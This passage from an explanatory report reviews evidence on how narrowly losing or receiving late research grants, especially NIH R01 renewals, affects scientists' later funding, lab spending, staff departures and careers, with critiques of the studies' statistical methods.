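Wang and colleagues tested the first explanation, selection, in two ways. They compared the earlier records of the near misses and winners who stayed, and found no significant difference. They also removed the winners who had published the fewest hit papers from the largest number of papers, until both groups had lost the same share of people. This artificially improved the winners' results, but the near misses' papers were still more likely to be hits and had more citations. The researchers concluded that selection might explain part of the near misses' advantage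 but not all of it.

They also asked whether the winners had got worse, perhaps because they felt bound to the ideas they had proposed. To test this, they compared the near misses with clear winners, who had scored well inside the cutoff. The clear winners had much better records before the decision, but the two groups performed about equally well over the next ten years. This fits the idea that near misses improved, but the comparison again leaves out the near misses who had dropped out.

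If near misses did improve, it is unclear how. Wang and colleagues checked whether these applicants had taken up more novel research, gained better-known collaborators, changed direction or moved to another institution. They found only a slight tendency to publish on popular topics, which did not account for the difference. They suggest that effort or determination may be responsible, which would be hard to see in publication data.

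### A replication with six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, tested both the Dutch and the NIH findings on one dataset. They collected 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. Most of these programmes had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated where the funding line fell in each competition. They then took the five funded and five unfunded applicants closest to each line, which gave them 1,699 early-career applicants.

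Across all early-career applicants, 26% of winners later won a grant meant for more senior researchers, compared with 15% of losers. Near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to come from differences between winners and losers that existed when they applied. The p-value for the gap near the cutoff is 0.087, which in this analysis means an 8.7% probability that the true difference is zero or favours the losers. This is some evidence for a Matthew effect near the cutoff, but a far smaller one than the 16-point effect in the Netherlands.

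The average also combines very different results from different funders. At the Luxembourg National Research Fund, 46% of narrow winners later won a senior grant, compared with 14% of near misses. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), near misses did better, by 50% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Luxembourg encourages its grant holders to apply again, while CIHR offers temporary grants to some highly ranked losers. The Research on Research Institute, which led the study, overstates the result near the cutoff when it reports evidence of the Matthew effect "across all funders and countries" in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*.

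To find out how early funding leads to later funding, Traag and colleagues built a statistical model of all the applications, including those far from the funding cutoff. The model estimates each applicant's underlying quality from review scores and citations. Applicants of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years if they were funded and a 29% chance if they were not. Earlier funding did not raise the review scores of later applications, and may have lowered them slightly.

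Narrow losers in these programmes therefore fell behind mainly because they reapplied less often. In the Netherlands, narrow winners also did better when they applied again, but Wang and colleagues note that earlier grants count as a sign of merit in the Dutch scheme. The replication also tracks people only within one funder, so a loser who later won money from another agency or in another country counts as someone who never reapplied. This may exaggerate how much losers fell behind.

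To compare with the NIH finding, Traag and colleagues measured how often each person's work was cited relative to papers from the same field and year, with an average paper scoring 1. They looked first at applicants near the funding cutoff who applied again five years later. Papers published between the two applications scored 6.35 for those who had lost the first time and 3.90 for those who had won (p = 0.019), which looks like the pattern at NIH. Removing the weakest winners, as Wang and colleagues had done, reduced the difference only somewhat.

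But the losers' advantage disappeared when Traag and colleagues included everyone near the funding cutoff, even those who had not applied again. It also disappeared at every funder when they allowed ten years between applications instead of five. At NIH, the applicants who narrowly missed funding and stayed were still ahead in years six to ten.

The journal *eLife* published three reviews with its version of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. The second reviewer observed that the losers' advantage seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, and thought the paper should have said more directly that the effect does not generalise. At two of the Canadian funders, the difference was in the opposite direction, though not significant. At the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, nobody near the funding cutoff applied again.

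Austria is also unusual in that, among all its early-career applicants, losers were more likely than winners to win a later grant (23% versus 16%). The third reviewer noted that the paper does not explain why. The first reviewer suggested a different reason for winners' low citation rates. Many early-career awards require a new line of research, and papers in a new area may take longer to attract citations. Losers could then look better for a few years even if they had not improved and there had been no selection.

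### Selection among survivors

Traag and colleagues think that losers mostly reapply when their work has gone well in the meantime, while winners reapply either way. This could make failure look beneficial even if funding had no effect on anyone's work.

Suppose 100 people narrowly win a grant and 100 narrowly lose. Each group contains 50 strong scientists, whose papers have an impact of 2, and 50 weak ones, whose papers have an impact of 1. Half of the winners apply again, regardless of strength. Among the losers, 35 strong scientists and 5 weak ones apply again.

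| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact of everyone who applied at first | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| People who apply again | 25 strong, 25 weak | 35 strong, 5 weak |
| Average impact of those who apply again | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| Average after removing the ten weakest winners | 1.625 | 1.875 |

Losing raised nobody's impact, but the losers who apply again have 25% higher impact than the winners who do. Removing ten weak winners, as in the test by Wang and colleagues, leaves 40 people in each group. The losers are still ahead because 35 of them are strong scientists, compared with only 25 of the winners.

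Regression discontinuity does not solve this selection problem, because the comparison of hit papers leaves out everyone who stopped competing. Checking applicants' earlier records helps only if selection depends on something visible in them. If losers decide whether to continue after seeing how their next few papers do, the winners and losers who stay could have had identical records when they applied.

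Wang and colleagues still have a reasonable defence. Removing the weakest winners more than corrects for the extra losers who left, as long as everyone who stays after losing would also have stayed after winning. The example breaks that condition, because ten more strong scientists apply again after losing than after winning.

That assumption is more plausible at NIH than in the replication. Traag and colleagues counted people who applied to the same funder exactly five years later, and a winner whose career was going well could easily have had no need to apply that year. Wang and colleagues counted any later NIH application or award, and most strong biomedical scientists with an R01 would eventually want another NIH grant. They also repeated their analysis for everyone who kept publishing, whether or not they stayed in the NIH system, and reached the same conclusions. Selection through reapplication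 cannot fully explain that result, although people who keep publishing are also a selected group.

The replication also leaves the NIH result open because it contains no NIH applications, its funding lines are less exact, and it measures average citations instead of hit papers. Traag and colleagues' statistical model is inconclusive too. In their main version, funding raises later citations, but the effect becomes negative if they assume that citations reflect quality more closely.

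Wang and colleagues can still claim that a near miss is not a bad sign about someone who carries on, whether failure improves people or only filters them. Their case that failure causes the improvement is weaker, because the difference per person is uncertain, they found no mechanism for it, and the replication found no advantage once it included all the near misses. Traag and colleagues have shown that selection could produce this kind of result, but not that it did so at NIH.

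The evidence that some near misses stop competing is stronger, because it does not depend on comparing survivors. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), written for an advisory committee of the American Geophysical Union, cites the Dutch and NIH studies as evidence that missing an early opportunity can permanently alter a career. Both studies support this, but they measured different losses. The Dutch near misses mostly stayed in academia and applied for fewer large grants, while the study of NIH applicants does not show whether those who disappeared were still doing research elsewhere.

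### Fellowships and later independence

Postdoctoral fellowships come earlier still, before most scientists have their own lab. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* examines whether NIH's fellowships helped people who applied from 1996 to 2008 become independent, defined as winning an R01 or similar grant at least four years after applying for the fellowship. NIH decided about one in eight applications out of score order, so the study matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds instead of using a cutoff.

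Before matching, 20.4% of fellows and 12.2% of unsuccessful applicants later won an R01. Matching reduced this 8.2 percentage point difference to between 2.6 and 4.6 points, depending on which characteristics the economists used. The award, which cost about $120,000 over two years, would still have increased the chance of winning an R01 by between a fifth and two-fifths.

The true effect may be smaller. When the economists limited the sample to people who had applied to the same institute in the same year and matched them on review score alone, the difference was 1.0 point and not statistically significant. Their largest estimates come from matching on many characteristics. This gives less weight to the review score, so the fellows may have had better scores than the people matched with them.

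As in the other studies, much of the difference comes from who applies. In the sample used for matching, 42% of fellows and 29% of unsuccessful applicants later applied for an NIH research project grant, a category that includes the R01. Of those who applied, 63% of the fellows and 57% of the others won at least one. The gap in application rates accounts for roughly four-fifths of the raw difference in the share who won these grants. The economists suggest that writing a fellowship proposal prepares people to write larger ones, but the unsuccessful applicants had written proposals too. A better explanation is that the fellowship gave people time to develop their own project, or the confidence to apply.

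The UK Medical Research Council funds researchers seeking their first grant as a principal investigator. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 applicants from 2006 to 2016 who reached the final stage, of whom 408 won. The study weighted the sample so that winners and losers had similar ages, publication records and earlier funding. The winners later received more research income but did not publish more papers or receive more citations overall, much as in the Netherlands.

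Stavropoulou and Viney found that women who won awards received significantly more citations than women who lost, but found no such difference among men. They suggest that mentoring and maternity support may have made the awards more valuable to women. But the difference between the estimates for women and men is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder, so their comparison probably overstates how much income an applicant loses by failing in a single competition.

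## Payroll and tax records from labs whose renewals came late

Studies at the funding cutoff follow grant applicants, but most of a grant's money pays other people, some of whom may leave before the PI wins another award. Two studies follow whole labs through the weeks or months between the end of one R01 and the start of its renewal. Tham used university payment records to track what the labs spent and whom they paid. Tham and colleagues then linked the staff to tax records to find out where they went. The Good Science Project knew of no earlier paper that had closely examined what happened to staff after a delayed renewal.

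### Comparing late renewals with punctual ones

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the gap for changes that happen in every lab. Labs usually build up their spending in the first year of an R01, hold it steady and then cut back in the final year. Postdocs and students also leave all the time because their training ends. Both studies therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one:

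effect of a gap = change in labs renewed late − change in labs renewed on time

In a hypothetical example, 100 people work in labs whose renewals came late and 100 in labs whose renewals came on time. A year after the grants expire, 60 people from the late labs are still on a grant payroll, compared with 70 from the on-time labs. The late labs lost 40 people, but 30 would probably have left anyway, so the estimated effect of the gap is a loss of 10. The two groups can start at different levels because the method compares only the changes.

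The method assumes that, without the gap, the late labs would have changed as much as the on-time labs did. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains that the subtraction gives the effect only if this assumption, called parallel trends, holds. Researchers usually check whether the two groups were moving in parallel before the gap. Parallel movement supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that groups can move together before an event and still drift apart afterwards for unrelated reasons.

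Both studies compare only grants that NIH eventually renewed. An R01 that NIH never renews is hard to compare with one renewed on time, because reviewers thought less of it or the PI had already decided to wind the project down. Late and on-time renewals are more alike, because the labs are at the same stage of the grant cycle and NIH judged all of their projects worth continuing.

This choice means the results describe a delay, not a loss. Every PI in the data got the money before the fiscal year ended, but during the gap many could not be sure they would. Tham treats a gap as two problems: the lab cannot draw on its grant for a while, and the PI does not know when or whether the next one will start. A PI whose renewal eventually fails may go through the same months of waiting and then lose the grant. The harm from a delay is therefore a plausible minimum for the harm from a failed renewal,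 at least in labs with no other money.

### Spending month by month

Tham's payment records came from 31 universities and covered various years between 2001 and 2018. The sample contained 356 renewals in labs with a single R01 (72 late) and 693 in labs with several (165 late). Tham followed each lab from 11 months before its grant expired to 12 months after, adding up spending from all of the PI's NIH grants. For each month, the estimate is the difference between late and on-time labs minus the difference at the start.

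Tham compared grants whose expiring terms were equally long. R01s last at most five years, so a six-year term usually means the PI has already used a one-year extension with no extra money. Such a PI cannot extend again, and these grants were more likely to have a gap.

Among labs with a single R01, those renewed late began to spend less than those renewed on time about three months before the grant expired. The late labs still had their old grants at that point, so the likely explanation is that the on-time labs had started to spend their new ones. NIH allows PIs to request permission to incur costs up to 90 days before a grant begins, and a university administrator told Tham that PIs did this "quite often". Late labs could also have been holding money back, for example by putting off hiring a postdoc, but the administrator said saving funds for later was uncommon.

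Spending kept falling into the first month after expiry. Tham estimates that, at the lowest point, it was 96% lower in the late labs than in the on-time labs. The late labs caught up about nine months after expiry. Over the 16 months from the first divergence to the end of the data, the estimated shortfall is 52%.

The nine months are an average across short and long gaps, so they don't show how fast a lab recovers once it is paid. Tham therefore lined the labs up by the start date of the new grant. Spending jumped when the money arrived but took about three months to return to the level of the on-time labs. Total spending recovered about as quickly after long gaps as after short ones. On this pattern, a lab with an 88-day gap, the median in the later study, would spend less than normal for about six months after its old grant expired.

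Most of the fall in spending came from payments to staff. In the month after their grant expired, PIs with a single R01 paid about 87% fewer people from their NIH grants than they would have without the gap. Payments to suppliers fell by 93% at their lowest and took longer to recover. A lab can put someone back on a grant payroll within a month, but it may have little reason to order materials until its experiments are running again.

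Someone who disappears from one PI's payroll may have moved to another grant, so Tham also followed individual employees whom the PI had paid in each of the first three months of the data. Most of the difference between late and on-time labs disappeared within a year. But among labs with a single R01, postdocs in late labs were still 13 percentage points less likely than those in on-time labs to be on any grant payroll a year after expiry. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff.

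The administrator's account suggests why postdocs fared worst. Universities sometimes cover costs during a funding gap, but they pay for things such as live animals more readily than for salaries. A PI in difficulty might be advised to shrink the lab. Graduate students could then teach or find a new mentor, while postdocs would have to find another job. So some people who dropped off grant payrolls were probably still working, paid by the university.

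### How much did spending fall?

The figure of 96% is easy to misread. It does not mean that the typical late lab stopped nearly all of its spending. Tham's method works with a transformation of the dollar amounts, the inverse hyperbolic sine:

arcsinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

For large amounts, this transformation behaves like a logarithm, so economists often read differences in it as percentages. Unlike a logarithm, it is defined at zero, which is useful when some labs spend nothing in a month. But Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that the result is not a percentage when the event being studied pushes some outcomes to zero. Unlike a percentage, the estimate then depends on whether the researcher measures money in dollars or cents, and changing the unit can make it arbitrarily large or small.

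A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Ten labs each spend $17,100 a month, the median for single-R01 labs at the start of Tham's data. A gap makes three of them stop spending, while the other seven carry on as before, so total spending falls by 30%. On the transformed scale, each of the three labs falls by arcsinh(17,100), or 10.44, so the average fall across all ten is 3.13. The usual conversion back to a percentage, e^(−3.13) − 1, gives a fall of 96%.

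| Unit used for the same ten labs | Estimated fall in spending |
|---|---|
| Cents | 99% |
| Dollars | 96% |
| Thousands of dollars | 65% |
| True fall in total spending | 30% |

The real labs may have been closer to this example than the headline figure suggests. In Tham's plot of every lab's spending, some late labs were at zero, but a substantial share kept spending about as much as the on-time ones. The average fall in dollars could therefore have been far smaller than 96%. The 52% figure for the whole period and the figures for staff numbers and suppliers come from the same transformation, so they need the same caution.

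Chen and Roth recommend estimating the change in average dollars first and then expressing it as a percentage of the average. That would give a better idea of how much research money went unspent, but not necessarily of the harm, because an average loss of 30% can hide three labs that have lost everything.

The problem does not affect the results for individual employees, because a person is either on a grant payroll or not. It also does not cast doubt on the pattern over time, in which late labs fell behind around the time their grants expired and most recovered within a year. The safest description of the spending data is that some labs with a single R01 stopped during the gap, while others continued.

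### Too short to show up in publications

Tham then looked for an effect on papers. This part did not require payment records, so Tham could use a much larger sample. The sample covered renewals from 1989 to 2006 at any institution, including 10,890 in labs with a single R01, of which 1,956 were late. Tham matched late and on-time PIs on gender, career age and earlier publications, and followed them for five years after the grant expired.

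None of the estimates differs significantly from zero. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors, treating small differences on the transformed scale as rough percentages.

| Labs | Change in papers | 95% interval | Change in citation-weighted papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One R01 | 0% | −3% to +3% | +1% | −4% to +7% |
| Several R01s | −2% | −5% to +1% | −2% | −7% to +3% |

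Tham concludes that the estimates are too imprecise to show whether gaps affect output. The intervals are narrow enough to make a large average loss unlikely, but a short delay would not be expected to cause a large loss anyway. A gap of 88 days is just under 5% of five years, so a lab that produced nothing of value during the gap and never made up for it would lose about 5% of its five-year output. A lab that lost half of that work would lose about 2.4%, which is well within the interval for labs with one R01.

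Labs may also lose less than this, because a PI without money for experiments can still write up old results or plan new work. Universities may provide bridge funding, in which case the harm appears in their budgets and not in the lab's publication record. The delay between research and publication also varies, which would spread any loss over several years.

Bias is unlikely to have masked a large effect on publishing. If NIH tends to renew its best projects first, late labs would publish less for reasons unrelated to the gap, and the method would exaggerate the harm. Tham found no sign that the late PIs had been on a worse trajectory before their grants expired. A lab that loses staff for a few months and then gets its full grant seems able to keep publishing at about the same rate. This result is only weak evidence about labs that never get the grant, and it doesn't show where the missing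 staff have gone.

### Where the staff went

Tham and colleagues used tax records to track the roughly 4,200 people who worked in the single-R01 labs in their study. They again compared labs with late renewals to labs with on-time renewals. Their main outcome was nonemployment, which includes moving abroad.

A funding gap of more than 30 days increased the share of people not working in the United States by about 3 percentage points. The increase was 6.1 points among trainees (postdocs and graduate students) and about zero among faculty.

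Using the 2020 census, Tham and colleagues found that about half of those pushed into nonemployment appear to have left the United States for good. These people were also 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so most do not seem to have continued their research at a lab abroad, although the publication data could miss emigrants who changed fields or published under another name. The other half were apparently still in the country but had no earnings in the tax records.

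These percentages represent few people. If a fifth of the 4,200 people worked in labs with a gap, in line with the share of R01s renewed late, then about 840 people went through one, and 3% of that is about 25 people. This rough count is consistent with the economists' estimate that gaps account for about 5% of all nonemployment in their data. The loss is one person for every 33 who went through a gap, or one in 16 among trainees.

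Tham and colleagues put this effect at about a third the size of motherhood's effect on nonemployment among biology PhDs. They also describe it as comparable to the effect of green card delays on whether foreign PhD graduates stay in the country. The size seems plausible, since a few months without a grant should be less disruptive than having a child.

#### What the 40% means

The paper's abstract describes the 3-point rise in nonemployment as a 40% increase. That percentage compares the 3 points with the rise expected without a gap, so it does not mean that the share of people not working went from about 7.5% to 10.5%. Even without a gap, nonemployment would have risen from 4.2% to 12.3%, because some members of any lab stop working or move abroad over the following years. The gap added about 3 points to this expected rise of 8.1 points, which is 37% when calculated from the rounded figures.

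| The 3-point effect compared with | Size of the comparison figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The level before the grant expired | 4.2% | 71% |
| The change expected without a gap | 8.1 points | 37% |
| The level expected afterwards without a gap | 12.3% | 24% |

All three percentages describe the same effect. A gap raises the chance of ending up without a US job from about 12% to about 15% (last row), which is probably the most useful comparison for someone joining a lab. The 40% figure is a fair measure of how much faster people left, but it makes the risk to any one person sound larger than it was.

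#### Leaving the university and leaving for good

*The Effect of Funding Delays on the Research Workforce* (Cheng, Perlman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the same study, found that staff in labs whose renewals came late were 5 percentage points less likely to work at a university in the first two years after the gap. About half of this difference came from people who moved to other US employers, and the other half from people who stopped working in the US.

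After two years, the part of the difference that came from other employers disappeared. In the 2024 paper's figures, the comparison group eventually caught up, which supports the explanation that staff in the on-time labs also left universities, but a little later. The 2022 draft instead attributes the change to people returning to university jobs. Few postdocs and students stay at a university permanently, so for many of them the gap probably brought forward a departure that would have happened anyway.

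An early departure still takes someone from the lab in the middle of a project, perhaps the only person who knows how to run a particular experiment, and the trainee may leave without the paper needed for a better job. But research loses less than it does from a permanent exit, and the two losses should not be added together. The difference in nonemployment did not fade in the same way. In the 2022 draft, it was still 2.5 points six years after the gap.

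In that draft, Cheng and colleagues also compared people born in the United States with people born elsewhere, because they had no data on immigration status. The effect came mainly from the US-born, which is surprising because international staff often need a job to keep their visas. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Americans may be more willing to work abroad because they can easily return, while foreign-born staff may accept a worse job to stay. The data don't directly support either explanation, but the finding makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from foreign postdocs going home on schedule.

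#### Lower pay for those who stayed

People who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less after a funding gap than their counterparts in labs whose renewals came on time. Trainees and other non-faculty staff had the largest drop. Earnings could have risen instead, because a student who leaves early for a company may earn more than one who stays on as a postdoc. The lower earnings suggest that more people had to take a worse job or wait longer for promotion.

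This result excludes people without US earnings, so if the best-paid people left, the average would fall even if nobody's pay had changed. But too few people left for this to explain much. If three in every 100 left and each would have earned twice the average, the average for the others would be only 3% lower.

The 20% figure in the 2022 draft came from people who had US earnings in every year from one year before the gap to five years after it, which excluded anyone who spent even one year abroad or out of work. A sample this strict could introduce more selection bias. Cheng and colleagues report that the estimates were negative however they defined the sample, but varied in size. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that gaps reduced earnings, but less safe to treat 20% as exact.

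The main findings changed little between versions. The effect on nonemployment rose from 2.5 percentage points in the 2022 draft to 3 in the 2024 paper, and Tham and colleagues presented the same results at a conference in July 2024. The study was still a working paper as of mid-2026.

### The protection of a second grant

The same kind of gap disrupted labs with several R01s much less. Tham found that these labs' average spending stayed stable and that they paid about 22% fewer people in the month after expiry, compared with 87% fewer in labs with one R01. Tham and colleagues found no effect on where staff from the labs with several R01s later worked or what they earned.

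Staff who worked for PIs with several R01s were more likely to stay on the payroll throughout, presumably because the PIs used another grant to pay them when their money ran out. The 2022 draft opens with the account of an anonymous lab technician whose boss could at first guarantee only six months of pay. The technician then worked full-time in the lab for four years, paid from about half a dozen grants.

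*Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) makes the same argument about medical physics. Established PIs usually have several grants and enough infrastructure to absorb a temporary loss, while most new investigators depend on a first R01 to set up a lab. The paper presents this as an observation about how labs work, and the payroll data measure it.

Tham found that spending fell even in labs with several R01s when the gap lasted more than 90 days, by an estimated 73% at the lowest point. This figure also depends on the transformation, so the fall in dollars may have been much smaller. A second grant has its own project and budget, so a PI can only use it to cover a gap for so long. The staff in these labs still showed no lasting harm, perhaps because the PI kept people on and cut other costs.

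Some of the protection that a second grant seems to provide may also come from other advantages. Labs with several R01s had a median of eight paid staff and spent $40,200 a month, compared with four staff and $17,100 in labs with one. Their PIs were probably better known and better able to get help from a department or a colleague. Both studies also count grants that a PI held up to a year after the old one expired, so a PI who won another R01 during the gap would count as having had several. This leaves the less successful PIs in the single-grant group. Giving a second grant to a small lab might not protect it as well as these comparisons suggest.

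A second grant is also little help if its money is late too. The gaps in these studies affected about one renewal in five, so most PIs could still count on their other funding, and staff could look for work in nearby labs. But between October 2025 and late March 2026, NIH approved about 1,900 new and competitive grants, fewer than half the usual number, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). The university association AAU attributes the delays partly to NIH losing nearly 20% of its workforce. Because the earlier studies cover a period when most labs were paid on time, their estimates probably understate the harm when so many labs are waiting at once.

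### Did the gaps cause the departures?

Projects renewed late needed a resubmission more often than projects renewed on time, so the delays are not random. If weaker labs lose more staff even without a gap, the method will overestimate how many departures the gap caused.

A modest hidden difference between the late and on-time labs could produce the main result. The economists estimate that about 12% of the staff in late labs would have ended up without a US job even if the money had arrived on time. If the true figure was 15%, because these labs were in worse shape than the on-time ones, the effect would disappear. The economists cannot rule this out by matching labs on recorded characteristics, because the records do not include reviewers' doubts about a project.

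Several findings count against this explanation. If late renewal were just a sign of a poor project, the staff of larger labs with late renewals should also have left more often, and they didn't. Cheng and colleagues make this argument but acknowledge that it is not a true placebo test, because gaps could have affected those labs too. The argument is also weakened because a rejected renewal is less predictive of a lab's future when the lab has another R01, so its staff have less reason to leave even if the project is poor.

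Tham repeated the spending analysis using only labs at the same university with grants from the same NIH institute. The results were similar, although the sample was much smaller. This makes it unlikely that differences between universities or institutes caused the fall in spending. Differences between projects within an institute could still have contributed, but they matter less for spending than for careers, because a lab whose money has run out will spend less whether its project is strong or weak.

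Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm to people's later employment than gaps of 31 to 90 days, even though spending fell further and for longer after the longer gaps. This is the most awkward finding for the economists, because if people leave when there is no money to pay them, six months without a grant should do more damage than six weeks.

Chance may be part of the reason. The median gap was 88 days, so the short-gap and long-gap groups each include about half of the roughly 840 people in late labs. A 3-point effect in one group is about 13 people, so a few more or fewer departures could hide a real difference between the groups.

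Another possibility is that people decide to leave before anyone knows how long the gap will be. A postdoc whose contract ends with the grant has to look for work by the expiry date at the latest, and by then the PI may have nothing definite to offer. When the money comes six weeks later, the postdoc has already accepted another job. The uncertainty would then cause most of the harm, and the length of the gap would matter less.

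Interviews fit this account. One of the six PIs who spoke to Tham and colleagues said that the lab had "lost some really good people". David Cheresh, a prominent cancer researcher, told a newspaper that NIH's uncertainty about its budget affected his willingness to hire. Six interviews are too few to show how common such losses are, but they suggest that PIs were sorry to see these people go, which fits less well with the idea that labs with late renewals were shedding their weakest staff.

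Early-career scientists also say the uncertainty harms them. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), 89% of respondents said delayed funding had somewhat or strongly affected their future careers, and more than half of the PhD students, postdocs and junior scientists were unsure about staying in academia or did not plan to. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and many who say they might leave will stay. The tax records are better evidence because they show what people did.

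Resubmission suggests a third explanation, between the other two. If reviewers reject a renewal application a year before the grant ends, the PI may warn the postdocs to start looking for other jobs. Some leave, the resubmission succeeds, and the new grant starts a few weeks late. In that case, the rejection and the doubt it created would have caused the departures, not the gap. This would explain why longer gaps were no worse. It would also mean that part of the measured effect is the effect of a narrowly failed renewal on a team, even if the PI wins the money on the next attempt.

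Delays unrelated to the project would help to separate these explanations. NIH's institutes respond differently when the federal budget is late. During the shutdowns of fiscal 1996, more than 40% of renewals at the National Cancer Institute had a gap, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The payroll records do not go back that far, but Tham shows that the allergy institute still had fewer gaps in later years. If staff paid by the cancer institute were more likely to leave research in years with a late budget, and staff paid by the allergy institute were not, project quality would be an unlikely cause of the departures.

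## Career histories of investigators who lose a renewal

Tham and colleagues studied only labs whose renewals eventually came through. When a project loses its grant for good, the closest evidence is the PI's own history in NIH's records, which show who won another grant, who kept applying and who stopped. PIs have a lot at stake, because many academic researchers pay their own salaries out of their grants, as Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) point out in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*

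### After a first R01

*Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (2018), by Patricia Haggerty and Matthew Fenton, tracks 1,496 scientists who received their first R01 or similar large grant from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases between fiscal 2003 and 2010. It covers every later application they made for such a grant from any part of NIH through fiscal 2016, which gives 6 to 13 years of history for each person.

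| Outcome by the end of fiscal 2016 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Won at least one more large NIH grant | 855 | 57% |
| Applied again but won nothing | 467 | 31% |
| Never applied again | 174 | 12% |

Many PIs who won nothing after their first grant kept applying after it ended. Haggerty and Fenton's abstract can suggest otherwise, because it puts the average time to dropping out at five years for the 43% who won nothing more. Of these 641 people, 353 were still applying five or more years after their first award. All 353 must have been among the 467 who applied again, so about three-quarters of those who reapplied without success were still applying after five years.

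Some investigators who appear to have dropped out may have won another grant after the records ended. The records stop six years after the last group's first awards, so an investigator who won again in 2017 counts as never having won a second grant. Of the people first funded in 2003–2006, 60% won another grant, compared with 53% of those first funded in 2007–2010. Haggerty and Fenton suggest that the later group faced stricter paylines, but its shorter follow-up would also lower the figure.

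They also report on an older group from the same institute, first funded between 1986 and 2003. These PIs left the applicant pool fastest between the fourth and fifth years, when first grants usually run out. By year five, 32% had left, and by year 15, half had. Half of a comparable group in the rest of NIH had left after ten years.

These figures describe the survival of PIs, not of projects. A PI whose renewal failed counts as a success if they won a grant for something else, while those who never applied for another large grant count as failures alongside those whom NIH repeatedly turned down. Most attempts to stay funded were proposals for new work. Among people who applied again, renewals made up 17% of the typical successful PI's applications and 10% of the typical unsuccessful PI's. At NIH's general medical sciences institute, only 36% of new investigators' first R01s had won a renewal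 by 2014. The two sets of figures cover different years and institutes, but together they suggest that many PIs stay in research after the project that launched their lab has ended.

PIs whose grants end now are less likely to win new funding. NIH success rates fell in fiscal 2025, the agency again made fewer awards in 2026, and AAMC found that applicants have been waiting longer for them.

### Who won again

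Haggerty and Fenton found that people who won another grant differed from unsuccessful applicants on almost every measure. The table shows the median for each group.

| Per person | Won again | Applied without success |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank of first grant (lower is better) | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Years from first award to next application | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Applications per year | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Applications rejected without discussion | 33% | 50% |

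Haggerty and Fenton interpret these numbers as evidence that the successful scientists are persistent and write good proposals. When they put all their variables into one model, PIs with a low share of undiscussed applications had five times the odds of winning again. But this is partly circular, because NIH rarely funds an application that its reviewers did not think worth discussing. A PI who wins will therefore almost always have at least one discussed application, which lowers their undiscussed share. The number of applications has a similar problem. Applying more often gives a PI more chances, but PIs with promising results also have more to propose, and those who have already won a second grant have staff to help write the next proposal.

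Characteristics that predate the later applications are more informative, because later success can't have caused them. One is the PI's institution. Haggerty and Fenton sorted US institutions by how many of the 1,496 first-time grant holders they employed. At the 21 institutions with the most first-time grant holders, 70% of PIs won another grant, compared with 47% at institutions with five or fewer. Haggerty and Fenton speculate that young researchers benefit from having many peers around them. Rich universities can also cover salaries between grants, and they may hire stronger scientists.

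How easily a PI won the first grant also predicts whether they win again. From 2006 the institute applied a more generous payline to new investigators, and it funded some applications that missed even that payline. Of the PIs first funded between 2006 and 2010, 60% of those within the generous payline later won again, compared with 48% of those beyond it. Reviewers had therefore, on average, rated the eventual losers lower several years before they lost. In a simple comparison of winners and losers, differences that were there from the start would look like effects of losing funding.

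The 57% is also weak evidence of how well a lab recovers once its money has run out. The typical successful PI applied again within nine months of the first award, with years of money left, so many may have had a second grant before the first one ended and never gone without funding.

### Matching renewed and unrenewed PIs

Researchers who cannot use a funding cutoff often turn to matching. They pair each PI who won a renewal with one who did not but looked much the same beforehand, and then compare what the two did next. With dozens of characteristics to consider, exact twins are rare, so a common approach reduces everything to one number, the propensity score:

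propensity score = predicted chance of renewal, given the PI's recorded characteristics

If a statistical model gives a renewed PI a 62% chance of renewal, the researchers look for an unrenewed PI with a predicted chance close to 62%. The two may differ on any one characteristic, but across many pairs the renewed and unrenewed groups should be alike on everything in the model.

Li and Bai (2025), in *The influence of grant renewal on research content*, used this method to compare PIs who won a renewal at the end of their first R01's initial term with PIs who did not. They applied difference-in-differences to the matched groups to remove any constant difference that the matching missed. They analysed the text of papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, rather than counting papers. They measured how likely each PI was to switch research content and how diverse and novel the PI's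 work was.

PIs who did not win a renewal were more likely to change topic than matched PIs who did, and their work was more diverse and less novel. Li and Bai conclude that continued funding helps PIs innovate within a chosen area.

The switching result is unsurprising, because a renewal pays for more work on the same project, while a PI without one usually has to propose something else to get money. It still suggests that losing a grant changes what a lab works on even when the lab survives, which a count of papers would miss. The novelty result is less obvious, since one might expect a project in its second term to be running out of new ideas. If renewal caused the difference, then the topic changes that follow a lost grant do not, on average, make the research more novel.

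It is harder to say whether renewal caused this. NIH's public database lists awards but not rejected applications, so the unrenewed PIs include people who never applied for renewal as well as people NIH turned down. A PI who had already lost interest in the project might skip the renewal and move to another field, in which case the topic change would have caused the lapse. The comparison also leaves out PIs who stopped publishing altogether, because research topics can be identified only from papers. If those PIs were the hardest hit, the comparison understates the damage.

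### Risky projects win fewer renewals

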